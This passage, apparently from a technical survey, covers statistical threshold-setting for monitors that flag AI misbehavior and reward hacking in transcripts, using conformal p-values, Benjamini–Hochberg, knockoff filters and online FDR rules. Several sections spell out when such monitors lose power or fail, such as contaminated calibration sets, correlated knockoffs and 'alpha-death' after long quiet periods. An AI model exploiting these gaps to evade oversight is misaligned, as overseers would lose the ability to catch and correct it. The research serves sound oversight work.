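The largest k that meets the condition is 5, so the procedure flags five transcripts, including the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Suppose instead that the two most suspicious transcripts had been ordinary ones, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.55. The smallest p-value would then be 0.035, above its limit of 0.01, and none of the larger p-values would meet their limits either. The procedure would flag nothing, even though the other three transcripts it flagged before would have the same p-values.

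Ten times as many alarms also allow a cutoff ten times higher in the earlier batches of 10,000 transcripts. In a batch with no misbehavior, a few transcripts will have small p-values by chance, but usually too few to meet the condition.

### Why a shared calibration set is safe

The proof of the guarantee is short if the p-values are independent. Take one benign transcript, i, and let R(i) be the number of alarms the procedure would raise if that transcript's p-value were zero. Whenever the procedure does flag transcript i, lowering its p-value to zero changes nothing, so the actual number of alarms is R(i). The transcript therefore adds 1/R(i) to the FDP if its p-value is at most qR(i)/m, and otherwise adds nothing. Since R(i) depends only on the other transcripts, the chance of that p-value is at most qR(i)/m. The expected contribution is at most

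(qR(i)/m) × (1/R(i)) = q/m.

Adding this up over the benign transcripts gives an FDR of at most q times the benign share of the batch. This bound is close to q when misbehavior is rare.

Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration transcripts happen to have unusually low scores, every new transcript looks more suspicious than it should. Bates and colleagues calculated that the p-values of any two benign transcripts have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.001 for a calibration set of 1,000.

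Even a correlation this small can invalidate a method that adds up evidence across a whole batch. Fisher's combination test, for example, sums the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains anything unusual. Bates and colleagues showed that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false positive on 20.5% of clean batches. As the batch grows relative to the calibration set, the error rate approaches 50%.

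The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure avoids this because the dependence is positive. An unlucky calibration set that makes one benign transcript look suspicious tends to make others look suspicious too. A false alarm is then more likely to come with many other alarms, so it makes up a smaller share of the total. Dependence would be dangerous if benign transcripts got small p-values mainly when there were few other alarms.

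Benjamini and Yekutieli had already proved that the procedure keeps its guarantee under a formal version of this condition, called positive regression dependence on a subset. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values satisfy it, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) bases FDR control for outlier detection on this result. The proof assumes that the benign transcripts are independent. This assumption might fail if one user produces hundreds of near-identical sessions. Misbehaving transcripts can depend on each other in any way.

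### How much calibration data it takes

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is often too large to raise an alarm when misbehavior is rare. With m = 10,000 and q = 0.1, the limit for the kth smallest p-value is k/100,000. With 1,000 calibration transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which meets the limit only if k is at least 100, so the procedure flags either at least 100 transcripts or none. It can flag 100 if they all outscore every calibration transcript, or 200 if they all outscore every calibration transcript but one.

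If such a batch contains 50 bad transcripts and the monitor ranks all 50 above every benign one, the procedure will almost certainly still raise no alarm. The procedure is also much stricter than necessary on clean batches. The 10% limit would allow a false alarm in one clean batch out of ten, but the chance that 100 benign transcripts out of 10,000 outscore all 1,000 calibration transcripts is less than 1 in 10,000.

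When k transcripts outscore the whole calibration set, they can raise an alarm by themselves only if the set is large enough that n + 1 ≥ m/(qk).

| Transcripts that outscore the whole calibration set | Benign calibration transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99,999 |
| 5 | 19,999 |
| 20 | 4,999 |
| 40 | 2,499 |
| 100 | 999 |

Splitting the day's transcripts into smaller batches doesn't help, because each batch then has proportionally fewer clear cases. The requirement depends only on q and the share of transcripts that are clear cases. If that share is 2 in 100,000, the prevalence Axelsson assumed for intrusions, then a limit of 10% requires 499,999 benign records. His hypothetical site logs that many in half a day. Collecting that many transcripts takes much more work if a person has to read each one and confirm that it is benign.

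*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) shows that these requirements don't come only from the limit on the smallest p-value. It compares the procedure with an ideal version that uses the exact distribution of benign scores. The two perform about equally well once n reaches roughly m/(qk), where k is the number of bad items that the ideal version could detect. When a large share of the items are bad, 5 or 10 calibration items can be enough. But when n is well below m, no method that uses only the calibration scores and the new scores can both limit the FDR and match the ideal version for every possible distribution of scores. The paper's application, a search for faint galaxies, had about 3.3 million calibration values for a similar number of tests.

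A fixed FPR requires far less calibration data. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples for a target of 1%. In their tests with a fine-tuned classifier, the FPR averaged 0.6% with calibration sets of 100 examples, but it varied so much between sets that it exceeded the target for some of them.

Very low cutoffs also make the procedure sensitive to changes in benign traffic. Under a general bound from Bista and colleagues, the FPR can exceed its target by at most ε if the distributions of calibration and new benign items differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). An excess of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters when the target is 1%, but it can matter when the cutoff is very low. Suppose one new transcript in 1,000 is of a harmless kind that the calibration set lacks, and all of these get very high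 scores. A batch of 10,000 then has 10 extra false alarms, which make up a third of all alarms if the batch also has 20 real ones.

A weak monitor won't be useful even with plenty of calibration data. Bates and colleagues tested the method on seven standard datasets, using the same type of outlier detector for each and limiting the FDR to 20%. On average, the method caught 98% of the outliers in a dataset of space shuttle readings, 68% of credit card frauds and essentially none of the outliers in a collection of images. The average FDR on each dataset was never more than a fraction of a percentage point above the limit.

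### What the average leaves out

The FDR is an average over batches and calibration sets. An operator who keeps one calibration set for months sees many batches but only that one set. If the set is unlucky, every batch will have too many false alarms.

Bates and colleagues describe how much the true FPR depends on which transcripts happen to be in the calibration set. If the threshold is the ℓth highest calibration score, the true FPR follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is roughly the mean divided by the square root of ℓ. For a target of 1% with 1,000 calibration transcripts, ℓ is 10 and the standard deviation is about a third of the mean. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and rare misbehavior, the threshold is often the highest calibration score or close to it. When it is the highest, ℓ is 1 and the standard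 deviation is about as large as the mean.

With 2,499 calibration transcripts and batches of 10,000 transcripts that each contain 40 clear cases of misbehavior, the average FPR is 0.04%, or four false alarms per batch, so about 9% of alarms are false. But for one calibration set in twenty, the true FPR is above 0.12%. Such a set produces an average of 12 or more false alarms per batch, so at least 23% of alarms are false until the operator replaces it.

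Bates and colleagues' remedy is to increase the p-values enough that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration transcripts, the smallest p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. In the example with m = 10,000 and q = 0.1, raising an alarm would then take about 460 transcripts instead of 100. On the credit card data, the adjustment reduced the share of frauds caught only from 68% to 61%, but on a dataset of handwritten digits, it reduced the share of outliers caught from 42% to 10%.

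*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the FDP of the batch at hand, which an operator may find more useful. The method works because the conformal p-values of benign transcripts depend only on ranks, so their joint distribution is the same for every monitor and a computer can simulate it with random numbers.

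Suppose an operator decides in advance to set a single threshold at the highest score among 2,499 calibration transcripts. Among 10,000 new transcripts, an average of four benign ones will score above it, and the probability that ten or fewer will is about 91%. If 44 transcripts score above the threshold, the operator can be about 91% confident that at most 10 of them are benign, and therefore that the FDP is at most 23%.

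Song and colleagues extend this to all thresholds at once. They simulate many sets of benign p-values and count how many in each set fall below each threshold. They then draw a curve high enough that the count stays below it at every threshold in, for example, 90% of the simulated sets. The curve's height at a threshold is a limit on the number of false alarms there, and dividing it by the actual number of alarms gives a limit on the FDP. They tighten these limits by estimating how many transcripts in the batch are benign, since only those can cause false alarms, and by using the fact that adding five transcripts to a set of alarms can add at most five false ones.

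Because the bound holds at every threshold simultaneously, the operator can look at the results before choosing one. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee doesn't allow this. An operator who sees few alarms at q = 5% and tries 10%, then 15%, can't rely on 15% as a limit on the FDR. Song and colleagues simulated an analyst who does this with data about drug candidates, raising q in steps of five percentage points until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The true FDP often exceeded the analyst's final q but stayed below Song and colleagues' bound.

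The 90% bound was above the true FDP at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs on artificial data and in 92 of 100 on the drug data. Because it covers every threshold, it is looser at any particular one than a bound for that threshold alone, so it is less useful to an operator who always uses the same rule. Like the FDR guarantee, the bound depends on exchangeability.

### Misbehavior hidden in the calibration set

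So far we have assumed that the calibration set contains only benign transcripts. An operator who fills it with ordinary traffic from last month will probably include some misbehavior that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) show in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that this contamination usually leads to too few alarms rather than too many.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration transcripts are actually bad, and the monitor gives them the ten highest scores. For a target FPR of 1%, a new transcript must outscore all but nine of the calibration transcripts. A benign one can do this only if it outscores all 990 benign calibration transcripts, so the true FPR is at most about 0.1%. Bashari and colleagues prove a general bound for n₀ benign and n₁ hidden bad calibration transcripts:

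FPR ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F).

Here F is the expected share of the hidden bad transcripts that score at or below the threshold. If the monitor does better than chance, F is less than 1 − α and the FPR is below its target. If the monitor gives bad transcripts lower scores than benign ones, the FPR can exceed its target, but only slightly when there are few bad transcripts. With the same ten transcripts at the bottom of the ranking, the bound on the FPR is 1.01%.

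Lost alarms are a more serious problem, especially for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because its cutoff tends to fall among the highest few calibration scores. In the table above, 20 clear cases could raise an alarm with 4,999 calibration transcripts. If one of those transcripts is a hidden case of misbehavior that outscores all 20, their p-values double from 1/5,000 to 2/5,000. Raising an alarm would then take 40 such cases, so the procedure flags none of the 20.

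Deleting the highest-scoring calibration transcripts to fix this makes the threshold too low, because some of those transcripts are benign. Bashari and colleagues tested this on six sets of images in which 3% of the calibration images were hidden outliers, with a target FPR of 1%. The average FPR was 0.5% without any cleaning and 2.7% after they deleted the top 3% of calibration scores.

Their alternative, Label-Trim, has a person check the highest-scoring calibration items and remove only those that turn out to be outliers. With 50 labels, the average FPR was 1.0% and the detector caught 52% more outliers than it did without cleaning. Removing every hidden outlier would have raised that gain only to 55%. Using the 50 labels to build a small clean calibration set from randomly chosen items made alarms impossible at this target, because the smallest p-value from 50 items is about 2%.

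The guarantee for Label-Trim applies to a fixed FPR and requires at most α(n + 1) labels. That allows 50 labels at α = 1% with 4,999 calibration items, but only one if the cutoff is at the highest calibration score. In some of the paper's experiments, the method still kept the FPR on target with more labels than this, but none of the experiments used it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The results above concern accidental contamination. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, show that deliberately changing a few p-values, or even one, can break the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's guarantee.

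### Limiting bad items among those cleared

When the null hypothesis is that a transcript is benign, the FDR is the expected share of benign transcripts among the alarms. An operator may care more about the transcripts that raise no alarm, for instance if a company releases outputs to customers once the monitor clears them. If the null is instead that an output is bad, the same method can limit the expected share of bad outputs among those cleared.

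Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, take this approach. One of their examples is a model that writes reports on X-ray images. A report counts as acceptable if it is similar enough to one by a human expert, and the method selects reports that doctors can use without a further check. It trains a predictor of quality on some of the labelled examples and keeps the rest for calibration. In the terms of a misbehavior monitor, the p-value of a new output is

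p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that look at least as safe) / (n + 1),

where n counts all the calibration outputs, good and bad. A small p-value means that few bad outputs look as safe as this one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then picks which outputs to clear, and on average at most a share q of those are bad.

The limit is useful only if it is lower than the prevalence of bad outputs. If 0.5% of outputs are bad, a limit of 10% has no effect, because clearing everything already satisfies it. Only about 0.5% of the calibration outputs can count towards the numerator, so every p-value is far below 10% and the procedure clears the whole batch. A limit of 0.1% would be more useful. To clear 90% of a batch under that limit, the operator needs at least 1,111 labelled outputs, of which five or six would typically be bad. The cleared outputs must then look safer than all of these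 bad ones, unless the calibration set is larger.

The two nulls require different calibration data. With "benign" as the null, every calibration transcript must be benign, and the operator needs no examples of misbehavior. With "bad" as the null, the operator needs a labeled sample of outputs like those in deployment, with enough bad ones to compare against. Those bad outputs must also resemble the ones the model will produce later. Examples that a test team wrote on request may not, and a new kind of misbehavior that looks safer than the old kind could pass in large numbers.

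The choice of null also determines what happens to doubtful cases. A transcript with an inconclusive score raises no alarm if the null is "benign", but if the null is "bad", the monitor doesn't clear it and a person reviews it, as with an unselected X-ray report. A monitor with uninformative scores would therefore rarely raise an alarm under the "benign" null. Under the "bad" null, it would send nearly everything to review if the limit is well below the prevalence.

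Neither version limits the share of misbehavior that the monitor misses. If a batch of 10,000 outputs contains 50 bad ones and the monitor clears 9,000 outputs, 9 of them bad, it meets the limit of 0.1% but misses 18% of the misbehavior. Limiting that share requires a different method, such as conformal risk control.

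## Theory: setting thresholds with knockoffs and decoys

The conformal methods compare every new transcript with one shared calibration set, which has to be large when misbehavior is rare. The knockoff filter instead compares each item with its own synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff, which behaves like the original when there is nothing to find. The filter estimates the number of false alarms by counting the knockoffs that score clearly higher than their originals, without needing p-values.

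### The knockoff filter

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) presented the knockoff filter, a method for choosing variables in a regression. One application was a search for mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs. When mutations tend to occur together, one that has no effect on resistance can seem to matter because it often accompanies one that does. For each mutation, the method therefore constructs an artificial column of data that has the same correlations with the other mutations as the real column, but no link of its own to drug resistance. It then runs a regression on the real and artificial columns together.

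The regression starts with a penalty heavy enough to keep every variable out, and easing the penalty lets the variables in one by one. Each mutation gets a statistic W, whose size is the penalty at which either its real column or its knockoff first enters. W is positive if the real column enters first and negative if the knockoff does. If the mutation is irrelevant, the two columns are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of its size and the signs of the other irrelevant mutations.

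For any threshold t, then, about as many irrelevant mutations have W ≥ t as have W ≤ −t. The analyst doesn't know which mutations are irrelevant, but can count all those with W ≤ −t and use that number as a slightly pessimistic estimate of the false selections. The version of the method with an exact guarantee, called knockoff+, adds 1 to this count. For a limit q on the FDR, its threshold is the smallest t for which

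(1 + number of W ≤ −t) / (number of W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The filter selects every item with W ≥ t, or nothing if no t meets the condition. Here is an example with q = 10%.

| t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Ratio | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 0 | 1/18 = 5.6% | yes |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 3/30 = 10% | yes |
| 1.5 | 36 | 3 | 4/36 = 11.1% | no |
| 1 | 45 | 9 | 10/45 = 22.2% | no |

The smallest t that meets the condition is 2, so the filter selects 30 items. If one more item had a W of −2.5, the ratio at t = 2 would be 4/30, or 13.3%. The threshold would then rise to t = 3, and the filter would select only 18 items.

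With no large negatives, the ratio for k items is 1/k, which is 10% or less only if k is at least 10. At that limit the filter selects either nothing or at least 10 items, however extreme their scores, so a monitor using this rule would raise no alarm on a day with nine flagrant cases of misbehavior. The minimum is 20 items for a limit of 5% and 100 for a limit of 1%. Barber and Candès also describe a version without the added 1, which can select a single item, but it limits a less strict quantity than the FDR. That quantity adds 1/q to the number of selected items in the denominator, where q is the limit, so at q = 10%, five selections that are all false count as 5/15 instead of 5/5.

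The proof for knockoff+ is short. Let V⁺ be the number of false selections and V⁻ the number of irrelevant items with W ≤ −t. When the condition holds, the filter has selected at least (1 + V⁻)/q items, so

FDP ≤ q × V⁺ / (1 + V⁻).

At a fixed threshold, if n irrelevant items have a W at least that large in absolute value, the average of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than 1. The filter sets its threshold after seeing the data, but the average still can't exceed 1 if, given the absolute values, the irrelevant items' signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

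On a clean batch, the filter raises alarms much less often than its limit allows. With q = 10%, its first chance to raise one comes if the ten values of W largest in absolute value are all positive, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Later chances add almost nothing to that probability. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (Zhang, 2026) gives a formula for the total, which is about 0.1% however large the batch.

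The original method requires a linear relationship between the variables and the outcome. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) allows any relationship, but the analyst must know the joint distribution of the variables. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of variables and knockoffs unchanged, and W must change sign when a variable is swapped with its knockoff. In a genetic study of Crohn's disease, the method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the data.

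### From variables to single texts

A variable is a whole column of data, and the filter asks whether it adds information about an outcome. A monitor instead has to judge single transcripts. The natural statistic is then

W = monitor's score for the transcript − monitor's score for its knockoff.

This works with any monitor, because the difference in scores changes sign when a transcript and its knockoff are swapped. The guarantee also requires that swapping a benign transcript with its knockoff not change the joint distribution of the pair, and that different pairs be independent. Misbehaving transcripts don't need this symmetry, but their knockoffs should score lower than they do, or the filter will have no power. Meeting both requirements is difficult because the operator has to make all the knockoffs in the same way, without knowing which transcripts are bad.

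*A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) flags individual texts as part of a language model's training data. The null hypothesis is that the model didn't train on the text, and the knockoffs are paraphrases by a separate model. A text the model has already learned should change its parameters less in further training, so a smaller change gives a higher score. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on part of each of three datasets, then tested whether the filter could pick out that part. The table gives the measured FDR and then the power, at an FDR limit of 10%.

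| Dataset | GPT-2 | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 19.7%, 86.9% | 23.0%, 99.8% | 19.3%, 95.8% |
| XSum (news summaries) | 23.8%, 100% | 10.9%, 99.5% | 10.1%, 99.0% |
| BBC Real Time (news articles) | 10.1%, 34.9% | 7.1%, 98.0% | 6.7%, 97.3% |

The FDR exceeded the limit in seven of the nine cases, though in two by only 0.1 percentage points. Hu and colleagues attribute the excess to imperfect paraphrases. FDR control improved when they kept only a subset of the unseen texts for which W was more symmetrical, but choosing that subset requires already knowing which texts the model had trained on.

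These results come from comparing each text with the average of ten paraphrases, which reduces noise but also weakens the guarantee. Even if a text and its paraphrases are perfectly interchangeable, an unusually high score affects W by its full amount when it belongs to the original, but by only a tenth when it belongs to a paraphrase. If the scores have a long upper tail, large positive values of W will therefore be more common than large negative ones. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats the ten comparisons as independent coin flips, although they all involve the same original. But averaging can't be the main cause of the excess, since the FDR also exceeded the limit in seven of nine cases with a single paraphrase.

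*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, 2026) uses a language model's rewrites as knockoffs. A rewrite of an AI's text should be statistically similar to the original, while a rewrite of a human's text should look more machine-made. The null is that an AI wrote the text, so the discoveries are human texts, and the filter limits the share of AI texts among those it accepts as human. A teacher who wants to avoid falsely accusing students of using AI would need the opposite null, that a human wrote the text.

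Liu gives a condition that makes the symmetry exact:

P(T) × K(R given T) = P(R) × K(T given R).

P(T) is the probability that the AI writes text T, and K(R given T) is the probability that the rewriter turns T into R. The condition requires that writing T and then rewriting it as R be exactly as likely as writing R and then rewriting it as T. In the experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3-70B wrote the AI texts, but a different model, Gemma, rewrote them all, so there is no reason to expect the condition to hold exactly. With symmetry, half of the AI texts would have a positive W, but for one detector, L2D, only about 30% did for three of the four source models.

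To reduce such biases, Liu estimated the average W of AI texts in one subject area and subtracted it from the scores in the others. This requires some texts known to be by AI, so the method now needs calibration data. With the FDR limit set at 20%, the lowest Liu tested, the actual FDR ranged from 16% to 28% depending on the detector and the source model. L2D stayed below the limit and found 83% to 94% of the human texts, while a detector based only on likelihood found 22% to 44%. L2D's bias may have helped it stay below the limit, because AI texts that lean negative produce fewer false discoveries.

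### Decoys for patterns and features

Two other applications to language models are closer to the original use, since they select properties that matter across many examples. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, look for properties of questions that make a model's errors more or less common. Their procedure, JANUS, creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes-or-no labels across the questions. If R of the L real properties and D of the K decoys have an error-rate difference above some threshold, the estimated FDP is

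(L/K) × D / R.

Properties that pass this stage must also show a difference on held-out questions. In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS confirmed six patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5. Five involved the long chains of lookups that the researchers included to make some questions harder. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a limit of 10% and the same held-out check, confirmed the same six.

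JANUS did worse when there were no real patterns to find. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors to remove any such patterns and ran the procedure 50,000 times. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, the first stage selected something in 23% of runs, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. The formula has no added 1, so a single property that beats every decoy passes with an estimated FDP of zero. If all 141 differences were independent and interchangeable, the largest would belong to one of the 41 properties rather than a decoy 29% of the time. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the share of runs with a false selection to about 10%, and adding the held-out check with 100 decoys reduced it to 8.5%. Repantis and colleagues claim no FDR guarantee. In simulations with their sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time.

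Shuffling can also fail when some patterns are real. Barber and Candès simulated 100 correlated variables, 30 of which affected the outcome, and set an FDR limit of 20%. Knockoffs gave an FDR of 12%, while shuffled columns gave 46%. Shuffling removes an irrelevant column's correlation with the columns that matter, so the real column scores higher than its copy too often. A monitor's decoys would likewise have to reproduce whatever makes harmless transcripts look suspicious. If harmless cybersecurity work gets high scores because of its subject, comparing it with a decoy about cooking would make it look like misbehavior.

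*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies the knockoff filter to features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many components, few of which are active at once. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from one layer of the small model Pythia-70M and asked which helped to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With an FDR limit of 10%, the filter selected 129. Enkhbayar could not measure the actual FDR or power because nobody knows which features are relevant.

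The knockoffs in this study came from a normal distribution with the same covariances as the features. But many features are exactly zero on most reviews, while their normally distributed knockoffs almost never are. These features are therefore easy to tell from their knockoffs, which violates the swap condition, so the 10% limit may not hold. Enkhbayar also interprets the features with the most negative W as misleading patterns, but some large negative values are expected by chance, and the filter uses them to estimate the number of false selections.

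### What would a transcript's knockoff be?

No one seems to have published a knockoff filter for transcripts of misbehavior or for training rollouts (a model's attempts at a task during training). *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. It uses a simpler rule, flagging every transcript that a monitor scores at 50 or more out of 100. This threshold gave a false positive rate of 2.2% for a Gemini model and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano.

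Liu's condition, with benign transcripts in place of AI texts, offers a way to assess possible knockoffs.

**A paraphrase** meets the condition only if the paraphraser's style matches the monitored model's. If its wording is plainer and the monitor scores plain wording as less suspicious, benign transcripts will tend to score higher than their paraphrases and cause false alarms. Operators can measure such effects, as in the paraphrase tests of jailbreak detectors covered later. A more basic problem is that even a perfect paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so a paraphrase of a transcript in which a model breaks into a server still describes a break-in. A monitor that responds to what the model did will give both versions similar scores. Paraphrases work better for detecting training data because memorization depends on the exact wording.

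**A regenerated answer**, sampled from the same model with the same prompt and settings, matches the original's style exactly, but it is also as likely to contain misbehavior. If 50 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, about 50 of the regenerated ones will be bad too. Even a perfect monitor would then produce about as many large negatives as large positives, so their ratio would be near 1, far above a limit of 10%. The filter would raise almost no alarms, however often the model misbehaved.

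Regenerating the answers with a different, more trustworthy model would remove this problem, but the two models would differ in style and ability, so benign transcripts would no longer be interchangeable with their knockoffs.

**A matched benign twin** is a real transcript that a person has checked, from a similar task and of similar length. If the matching captures everything else that affects the score, a benign transcript and its twin are two draws from the same distribution, and the symmetry holds. A misbehaving transcript would usually score above its twin, so the filter would also have power. This makes the twin the most promising of the three, but a batch of 10,000 transcripts needs 10,000 checked twins, because reusing twins would make the pairs dependent. The conformal method needed only 2,499 calibration transcripts for a batch with 40 clear cases. The advantage of twins is that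 they compare each transcript with one from a similar task, such as one cybersecurity transcript with another.

Asking a language model to edit the misbehavior out of each transcript might be an easier way to make a twin, but it breaks the symmetry by pushing W toward positive values. The editor would leave most benign transcripts alone, giving a W of zero, and would tone down any that looked suspicious, giving a positive W. Hardly any transcript would have a large negative W. A clean batch with 100 suspicious-looking but harmless transcripts could therefore produce 100 large positives and no large negatives. The filter would estimate the FDP at 1% and flag all 100.

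In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) compare two artificial versions of a variable, one generated with the outcome and one without it, rather than real data with artificial data. If the variable is irrelevant, the outcome adds no information about it, so the two versions are interchangeable. Their method selects variables, but one could apply the idea to monitoring by passing both a transcript and its twin through the same rewriter, so that both show the same traces of rewriting. The twin would still have to match the transcript in other respects, and the rewriter would have to preserve any misbehavior.

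### What approximate symmetry costs

Small errors in individual knockoffs raise the FDR only slightly. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) considers knockoffs drawn from a slightly wrong distribution. If a measure of the error for each variable is at most ε, the FDR can rise from q to about e^ε × q. With ε = 0.1, a limit of 10% becomes about 11%.

Errors that many items share are more dangerous. Zhang gives an example with 11 benign items and a limit of 10%. A hidden coin flip makes every W in the batch positive with a probability of either 90% or 10%. Each W on its own is still equally likely to be positive or negative, but now they tend to be positive together. The filter raises an alarm only if the ten largest values are all positive, so the FDR is

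½ × (0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰) = 17.4%.

If the signs were independent, it would be 0.1%. In practice, the hidden coin could be an update to the rewriter that makes all of a day's knockoffs look slightly less suspicious.

The problem persists in larger batches. For normally distributed values of W with any fixed positive correlation, even 0.01, Zhang proves that the FDR on clean batches approaches 50% as the batches grow. The shared component is positive half the time, and when it is, a large enough batch almost always raises an alarm. The approach to 50% is slow, so a real batch with such a weak correlation could have a much lower FDR. The failure can also occur when the batch contains real misbehavior. In a simulation with 90 benign items, 10 bad ones and a stronger hidden influence, the FDR was 44%.

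The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under the positive dependence created by a shared calibration set. Zhang proves that this kind of dependence can invalidate the knockoff+ threshold, and that making the threshold formula more cautious doesn't solve the problem. The proof covers any fixed formula that uses only the two counts and never becomes stricter with more positives or more lenient with more negatives. For FDR limits below 50%, such a formula either never raises an alarm or has an FDR close to 50% for some data with this dependence. This happens because a lucky run of positive signs and a shared shift can produce the same two counts.

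A valid correction needs information about how the signs depend on each other. Suppose the odds that a benign item has a positive W are never above 1.5 to 1, even when the size of its W and all the other values are known. The FDR is then at most 1.5q, so an operator who wants a limit of 10% can run the filter at 6.7%, which raises the minimum number of alarms from 10 to 15. If the data don't come from a known distribution, the operator can estimate a bound on the odds from several independent batches known to be benign, but this again requires calibration data.

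## Theory: alarms that arrive over time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and the knockoff filter both need a complete batch. For example, in the earlier batch of ten, the transcript with a p-value of 0.035 raised an alarm only because other transcripts had p-values just above it. An operator who wants to cut off a harmful session can't wait for a batch to fill and must decide on each transcript before seeing the next.

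Using the same cutoff for every transcript doesn't limit the FDR. Suppose the operator flags every p-value of at most 0.01. If the model never misbehaves and the p-values are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N transcripts is 1 − 0.99^N, or 95% after 300 transcripts. Every alarm is then false, so the FDR is also 95%. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* that the FDR gets close to 100% if the stream is long enough.

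Running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure every night limits the FDR of each night's alarms, but not the FDR of all the alarms taken together. If each clean night has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a clean month has a 96% chance of at least one.

### A budget for false alarms

One cautious solution is to divide the permitted error among the tests. An operator who wants at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm can test successive transcripts at levels that add up to 10%, such as 5%, 1.7%, 0.8% and so on. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes this method, called alpha-spending, and its drawback: each test uses up some of the permitted error, so the levels fall towards zero. In this example, the thousandth transcript raises an alarm only if its p-value is below one in ten million.

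In Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* (2008), each test still uses up part of the budget, but each alarm adds to what is left for later tests. Their method limits the marginal FDR (mFDR), which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. The mFDR can be low when the FDR is high. Suppose half of all weeks are clean and produce one false alarm each, while the other half produce 99 real alarms each and no false ones. The mFDR is then 0.5/50, or 1%, but the FDR is 50%. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that alpha-investing is not generally guaranteed to limit the FDR itself, and proposes two rules that are.

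Ramdas and colleagues improved one of them into a rule called LORD++. The operator chooses an initial budget and a decreasing series of fractions that add up to 1. The rule spends the initial budget on successive transcripts in those fractions, and spends the reward from each alarm in the same way on the transcripts after it. Here is a short run with an FDR limit of 10%, an initial budget of 5%, and fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. The reward is 5% for the first alarm and 10% for each later one.

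| Transcript | Budget before | Level | p-value | Alarm? | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 2.50% | 0.40 | no | 2.50% |
| 2 | 2.50% | 0.83% | 0.07 | no | 1.67% |
| 3 | 1.67% | 0.42% | 0.62 | no | 1.25% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.25% | 0.001 | yes | 6.00% |
| 5 | 6.00% | 2.67% | 0.31 | no | 3.33% |
| 6 | 3.33% | 0.95% | 0.004 | yes | 12.38% |
| 7 | 12.38% | 5.51% | 0.03 | yes | 16.88% |

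The level for transcript 5 is 1/30 of the initial budget plus half of the first reward. After the first alarm, the levels used so far add up to 10% of the number of alarms, minus the remaining budget. In the table, this is 30% minus 16.9%, or 13.1%. The sum is a slightly pessimistic estimate of the number of false alarms, so dividing it by the three alarms gives an estimated share of false alarms of 4.4%. This estimate can't exceed 10%, because the budget can't go below zero.

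Ramdas and colleagues prove that the FDR stays within the limit if the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values from a shared calibration set are dependent, though later work by Fisher extends the guarantee to some kinds of positive dependence.

### After a long quiet period

Transcript 7 raised an alarm with a p-value of 0.03, which would have been too high to raise one for any of the six transcripts before it. Ramdas and colleagues use the word "piggybacking" for a run of bad decisions made possible by an earlier run of discoveries. A week of crude, easily caught misbehavior could therefore lead to a week of alarms raised on weak evidence.

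The opposite problem is "alpha-death", in which a long period without alarms lowers the levels until almost no transcript can raise one. Ramdas and colleagues suggest fractions that decrease more slowly than those in the table. Even with these, the level after 10,000 transcripts without an alarm is about 1.6 in ten million. A conformal p-value can be that small only if the calibration set has more than six million benign transcripts. With 99,999 benign calibration transcripts, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could flag a single clear case in a batch of 10,000. A well-behaved model produces long periods without alarms, so the monitor would have the least power when the first serious case appeared.

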